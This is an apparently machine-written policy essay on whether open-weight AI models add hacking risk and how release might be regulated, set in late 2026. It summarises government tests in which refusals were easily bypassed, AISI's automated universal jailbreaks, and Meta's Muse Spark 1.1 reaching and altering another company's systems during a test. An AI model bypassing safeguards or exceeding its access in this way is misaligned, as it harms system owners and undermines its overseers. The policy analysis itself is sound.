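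In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed the whole corporate attack in one of ten attempts, three months after AISI announced the first completion by any model. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11 but well behind the best American models at 28.5. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

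Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. The institutes gave it 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. It never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. A model only a few months behind the frontier can therefore be much less capable when the frontier is advancing quickly. AISI's Zero Energy results showed that the frontier has advanced again since.

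An open model can be useful to an attacker without matching frontier models. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users in an update. An attacker who studies a fix in that period can work out the flaw and use it against people who still have the old version. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

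This is direct evidence that an open model can do work that used to require a skilled specialist. In the invented example, existing tools would serve fewer of the requests that a closed model blocks. Calculating the marginal risk would also require knowing how often closed models block such requests.

### Whether closed models' safeguards work

The safeguards on the leading open models did little to stop the government testers. AISI reported that its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were largely unimpeded. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but the testers easily got past the refusals. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks on the simulated network. The institutes published the Kimi K3 findings before Moonshot released the weights, so they had tested the model as Moonshot supplied it, not a downloaded copy that someone had altered.

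A fair comparison would test closed models with their safeguards on, but CAISI explained that the testers had disabled the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full abilities, and that the public versions have them switched on. The results therefore show that closed models were more capable and that Kimi K3's safeguards failed, but not how many of the same attacks a closed model's safeguards would have blocked.

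Closed models' safeguards can fail too. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for getting around the safeguards of the best-defended systems with "universal jailbreaks", which work across many requests. This supports Hamin and Scott's refusal to take the laboratories' assurances on trust, but not their presumption that safeguards hardly matter, because a method developed by specialists at a government institute may be beyond most criminals. A closed model's developer can also fix a weakness once someone reports it, whereas an open model's developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

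The attacks Anthropic described in its September 2026 report on misuse are evidence for both sides. The attackers used closed Claude models, so the safeguards did not stop them all. But Anthropic could see the activity, investigate it and cut off access. If the attackers had run an open model on their own machines, no developer could have done this. Anthropic found no hacking with its strongest models, which might mean that their safeguards or access limits work better, or that Anthropic missed some cases.

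Hamin and Scott focused on whether safeguards prevent a model from giving useful answers. The 2026 cases suggest that detecting an attack afterwards may be at least as valuable, especially when agents work for hours and leave a long record on the developer's service. Hamin and colleagues acknowledged that open release removes this kind of monitoring, but they did not estimate how valuable it was.

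Developers of open models could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights by filtering the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well for open models of proteins, although fine-tuning might undo it. Filtering is harder for hacking, because the knowledge of code that helps an attacker exploit a flaw also helps a programmer fix it. Hamin and colleagues thought such skills were unlikely to develop in a way that benefited only defenders.

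## What software security suggests for rules on release

Hamin and Scott's presumption in favour of open release comes from computer security. People in that field have argued for decades over whether to publish tools that help attackers as well as defenders, and they have mostly decided to publish them.

### The case from security tools

Hamin and Scott cited SATAN, a free program from 1995 that scanned networked computers for known weaknesses. Administrators could use it to find what needed fixing, but so could intruders on someone else's network. They added that society also accepts search engines and vulnerability scanners, which help criminals but have many other uses.

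Cable and Black, staff at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), similarly wrote in *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons of Open Source* that the security community generally thinks open tools do more good than harm, partly because attackers can often get such tools even if no one publishes them. CISA told NTIA that it saw significant value in open models for cybersecurity, competition and innovation.

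In August 2024 Hamin and colleagues wrote that the defenders with most to gain from open models were small businesses, charities and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. These groups often have no security staff, so a free or cheap model that checks code or sorts through system logs could do work that nobody does now. Competition from open models also keeps prices down. An organisation that runs its own copy can test the model on its own systems and decide when to change versions.

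These benefits depend on defenders acting first. For tools that find vulnerabilities, Hamin and colleagues thought the best policy might simply be to get defenders to adopt them faster than attackers do. That is difficult when an open model can turn published fixes into working attacks before users receive the fixes, as in the 2026 Firefox test.

The comparison with SATAN is weaker for the most capable models. A scanner that looks for known weaknesses becomes less useful to intruders as administrators fix them, whereas a model that finds new weaknesses stays useful. The argument that attackers will get the tools anyway is also weaker for these models. A couple of programmers can write a scanner, but few companies can afford to train a leading model, so one company's decision to publish may change what criminals have. The argument is much stronger once a comparable model is already in circulation.

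### Inspecting, patching and withdrawing weights

Nobel and colleagues objected to the whole analogy between open weights and open-source software. Programmers can read open-source code, work out why it fails and send a correction to the project. Intel and AMD, for example, regularly contribute code to the Linux operating system so that it works well with their chips. Programmers who dislike a project's direction can also start an independent version, called a fork.

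People who have only a model's weights can do much less. They can fine-tune the model, but rebuilding it with a different design would require the training data, which developers usually keep private. Nobel and colleagues compared this to trying to work out a cake's ingredients and recipe from the finished cake. Outsiders can find faults by testing the model, and many testers may find more faults than a single company's staff would. Tracing a fault to its cause is harder. If a model overuses the word "delve", for instance, outsiders can only guess which part of the training data is responsible.

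Cable and Black agreed that users who have a model's weights but not its training data have only a limited ability to understand, verify or fix its vulnerabilities. They suggested that developers train on public data, or in a way others can verify, so that outsiders could be more confident that a model has no backdoor (a hidden way for someone to take control of it).

The same limits affect another of Hamin's lessons from software. Hamin and colleagues expected open models to spread AI development among many people, which would make it hard to regulate. Regulators had already struggled to set common standards for software because it is so varied and decentralised. This is true of the many applications and altered models that people build from published weights. But if only the original developer can retrain a model, few organisations will make the underlying models. A regulator can identify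 those companies and set rules for how they train and test, even if it cannot follow every copy.

Patching works differently for a model too. A software patch depends on people wanting to install it, and they usually do, because the flaw puts them at risk. Cable and Black divided harms from models into two classes. In one, the organisation running the model does not want the harm, as when a power company uses a model with a security flaw. The developer can publish a corrected version, and the company has good reason to switch. In the other, the person running the model intends the harm. A criminal will keep the old version or remove any protections the new one adds. Cable and Black accepted that malicious users would get around many protections, and thought the best defence against any kind of hacking was to design the target software securely from the start.

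Nobody can reliably withdraw model weights or code once they are published. In the Center for Data Innovation's comment to NTIA, Castro (2024) cited the case of Phil Zimmermann, who published the encryption program PGP in 1991. The US government investigated Zimmermann because PGP's encryption was stronger than export rules allowed, but it later dropped the case. Castro concluded that such restrictions are impractical, because they do not stop criminals from getting the technology, and counterproductive, because they deprive law-abiding users of it.

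PGP is good evidence that controls on published code are hard to enforce, but weaker evidence that controls on AI models are unnecessary. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. A criminal does not break into anyone's computer by encrypting messages, whereas a model that can attack a network does more direct harm.

### Who should bear the cost of failures

Hamin and colleagues ended the August paper with a warning from the history of software, whose vendors have profited without facing any consequences when their products proved unfit for use. They suggested that policymakers move more of the cost of making AI safe onto the companies that build it.

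Hamin had studied this problem earlier that year. *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (Hamin, Brackett and Herr 2024) explained that customers struggle to judge how secure a program is, and its maker pays little if it later proves insecure, so makers have little reason to spend money on security. Legal liability would change that by holding them responsible for harm or for failing to meet a standard. The report surveyed 123 articles on how such a system might work.

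Only nine of the articles discussed whether liability should cover open-source developers, and none supported the idea. Hamin, Brackett and Herr also opposed it. Academics and hobbyists publish much open-source code without pay, and the threat of a lawsuit might stop them. Contributors might also hesitate to send in security fixes if doing so made them liable. Deciding whom to hold responsible would be difficult when dozens or hundreds of people work on a program. The report instead suggested duties for vendors that build open code into the products they sell, which would give them a reason to check the code carefully and help improve it.

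Some of this carries over to AI. A student who fine-tunes a small model and shares it is much like a hobbyist programmer, but a company such as Meta or Moonshot employs the people who trained its model and is easy to identify. The reasons for sparing open-source volunteers therefore do not justify sparing every developer of open weights, although a company that gives a model away may have no contract or payment linking it to its users.

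Duties on vendors would help when a business carelessly builds a product on an open model, but they would do little about a criminal who downloads the same model, because no vendor is involved. Hamin and Scott also left open how to divide liability for autonomous agents among the model's developer, the developer of the software around it and the user.

Hamin, Brackett and Herr also asked whether a vendor should stay liable after releasing a fix that the customer failed to install. Continued liability would give vendors a reason to write secure code from the start, while ending liability once a fix is out would give them a reason to release fixes promptly. Open weights make the question harder, because some users will refuse the fix on purpose.

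### Hamin and Scott's proposals

Liability mostly applies after something has gone wrong, but Hamin and Scott's main proposals concern what should happen before a model's release. They wanted governments to develop standard tests for leading models, organised by the phases of an attack. For each phase, testers would compare the model with a skilled hacker and the best existing tools, then compare it with a beginner and easy-to-use tools. They would also test how many phases the model could link together by itself. They would test versions with and without safeguards, and for open models, the results without safeguards would matter most.

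In 2023 several AI companies had agreed to let governments test their models before release, but no law required it. Hamin and Scott proposed that lawmakers should consider making safety tests compulsory, and deciding what should happen after a bad result, if models kept improving in the most dangerous areas. They based this on how the Food and Drug Administration approves medical devices. Because a manufacturer cannot sell a device without approval, the agency can require each manufacturer to show that its own testing was adequate, instead of writing one set of security tests to fit every product.

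They also wanted academics, civil society groups and auditing firms to have a legal way to test leading models. When companies alone decide who may test, an auditor who publishes bad results risks losing access. They wanted the government to publish as much of what companies report as national security and trade secrets allow.

Hamin and Scott thought the EU's AI Act took roughly the right approach to open models. The text that leaked in January 2024 exempted them from many requirements unless they posed a "systemic risk", which it linked to the computing power used in training. The most capable open models would thus face testing like any other, while smaller developers would have less paperwork. Hamin and Scott also suggested grants or shared technical infrastructure to help open developers comply, and public funding for research on safeguards that work in open models.

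A threshold based on computing power is simple to apply, but it can miss what Hamin and Scott wanted to measure. NTIA warned that better algorithms and hardware would make such thresholds out of date. It cited Meta's Llama 3 8B, which beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several tests despite being too small to meet the executive order's definition of a dual-use model. A rule based only on size or computing power could therefore exempt a small model that was good at hacking.

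The proposals also conflict over who bears the burden of proof. The FDA's system keeps a product off the market until its maker has made the case for it, while a presumption of openness lets a developer publish unless someone else makes the case against it. Hamin and Scott did not discuss this conflict directly, but their step-change condition offers a way to resolve it. As long as tests show that models add little to existing tools, the burden falls on those who want restrictions. Once tests show a large jump, it shifts to developers of models with similar abilities, who would need approval before publishing.

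This only works if the evidence arrives before the weights are public. NTIA's idea of a "policymaking runway" helps with that. This is the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it, when NTIA thought restrictions would work best. Governments could treat a sudden jump in closed models' abilities as a warning and begin to require approval for open ones. The UK institute's 2026 estimate of the lag in hacking ability would give them four to seven months, which is very little time to pass a law, so the legal power to require approval would have to exist beforehand, even if officials did not use it.

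A second difficulty is that approval systems depend on controlling what goes on sale, as the FDA does with devices. Hamin, Brackett and Herr had noted this, and judged such systems unrealistic for software in general, which ranges from industrial controls to games by small independent developers. Approval for a handful of leading models would be far more manageable, but a foreign developer can publish weights without entering the US market.

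### Rival proposals

Hamin and Scott could accept the Center for AI Policy's proposed limits on high-risk weights for a model that tests had shown to be a step change. They disagree with the center about models whose abilities are uncertain. The better forecasting that the center asked for would let the government act before it had test results, but it would also make officials more likely to restrict something harmless. Hamin and Scott wanted decisions to rest on measured abilities because they distrusted both fear and hype.

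Castro shared Hamin and Scott's view that officials should look at how much risk a model adds, and thought it inconsistent to treat a chatbot more harshly than a search engine that finds the same information. But Castro opposed rules on developing and sharing models altogether, and preferred rules for specific high-risk uses, such as transport regulations for self-driving cars. Castro noted that when criminals began using cars to escape from bank robberies, the government strengthened law enforcement rather than banning cars.

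Rules on use suit a company that operates self-driving cars, because the regulator can identify and punish it. But hacking is already illegal, and criminals often work from countries that will not prosecute them. Castro also warned that restrictions would harm American developers while leaving the government with little power over models released abroad. Hamin and Scott's proposals are open to the same objection.

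NTIA recommended a process that could lead to either outcome. The government would first collect evidence through research and, where appropriate, compulsory audits. For each risk, it would choose indicators, thresholds and possible responses in advance. It would then evaluate the evidence, including the lag between open and closed models, and act if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits.

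An appendix illustrates how this might work for weapons. One indicator is how much expertise a person would need to build a particular weapon with a model's help, from a specialised doctorate to an average adult's knowledge. Another is how easy the materials are to get, from heavily regulated suppliers to a local shop. Together, the two indicators determine which responses officials would consider. A similar grid for hacking could use Hamin and Scott's categories of attack phase, skill and autonomy.

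NTIA listed possible responses that included blocking all public access to a model, allowing access only through a hosted service, and measures that do not restrict the weights, such as better filters for phishing emails. The agency thought that restricting weights would need significant evidence and substantial international agreement to be effective. It also recommended supporting openness, for instance through subsidies, while the monitoring continued.

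NTIA's process is more detailed than Hamin and Scott's single condition, and it covers many risks besides hacking. But NTIA did not set thresholds for restricting models, and Hamin and Scott did not say how large a step change would have to be. Under either proposal, officials would still have had to decide where to set the threshold, which is the most contentious question.

### Policy in late 2026

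The EU has kept the approach that Hamin and Scott favoured. The final AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk, which the law presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) that the European Commission gained the power on 2 August to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers.

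The United States has reportedly done almost the reverse. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary government testing of advanced models before release, and officials described the framework to AI companies in August. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Companies and officials might disagree about which models those are. Executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the voluntary testing would be risky.

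Chinese open models are also exempt, according to *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), in which the Chinese news site Guancha describes a Bloomberg report. Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so the details are hard to check.

The exemption followed a campaign by Nvidia and other companies against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. Guancha mentions that 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, signed a letter supporting open weights. Anthropic did not sign it, and its chief executive had called for compulsory government reviews of both open and closed models.

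The reported framework departs from Hamin and Scott's advice by exempting even the most capable open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of American press coverage by China's state news agency, says that open models might need review later if their abilities jump. That would resemble the step-change condition, but officials would first need to notice the jump. CAISI's assessments of Chinese open models give them some way to do that.

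MacCarthy (2026) argued in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that opposing a ban on open models was no reason to exempt them from safety reviews. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached and altered another company's systems during a test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy saw no sense in reviewing the closed model but exempting its open successor.

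MacCarthy also thought a ban on models that failed their reviews would be easier to enforce than critics assumed, because most users get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, which US law can reach. Determined criminals might still find a copy, but ordinary businesses would avoid the banned models. MacCarthy suggested cooperating with China to deal with developers and services abroad. Khawam (2026) likewise argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

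Castro had warned in 2024 that if the United States restricted open models, China would take its place. Washington did not ban their release, but Hedlin (2026) wrote in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese by September 2026. Hedlin wanted the government to make developing safer American models a national priority, which would go further than the research funding Hamin and Scott proposed. The government showed little sign of doing so in August, when the White House left open-weight AI off a list of 15 critical technologies, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.

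Lobbying has continued despite the exemption. Dille (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, that the Business Software Alliance was pressing lawmakers to keep these models available, citing lower costs across many industries.
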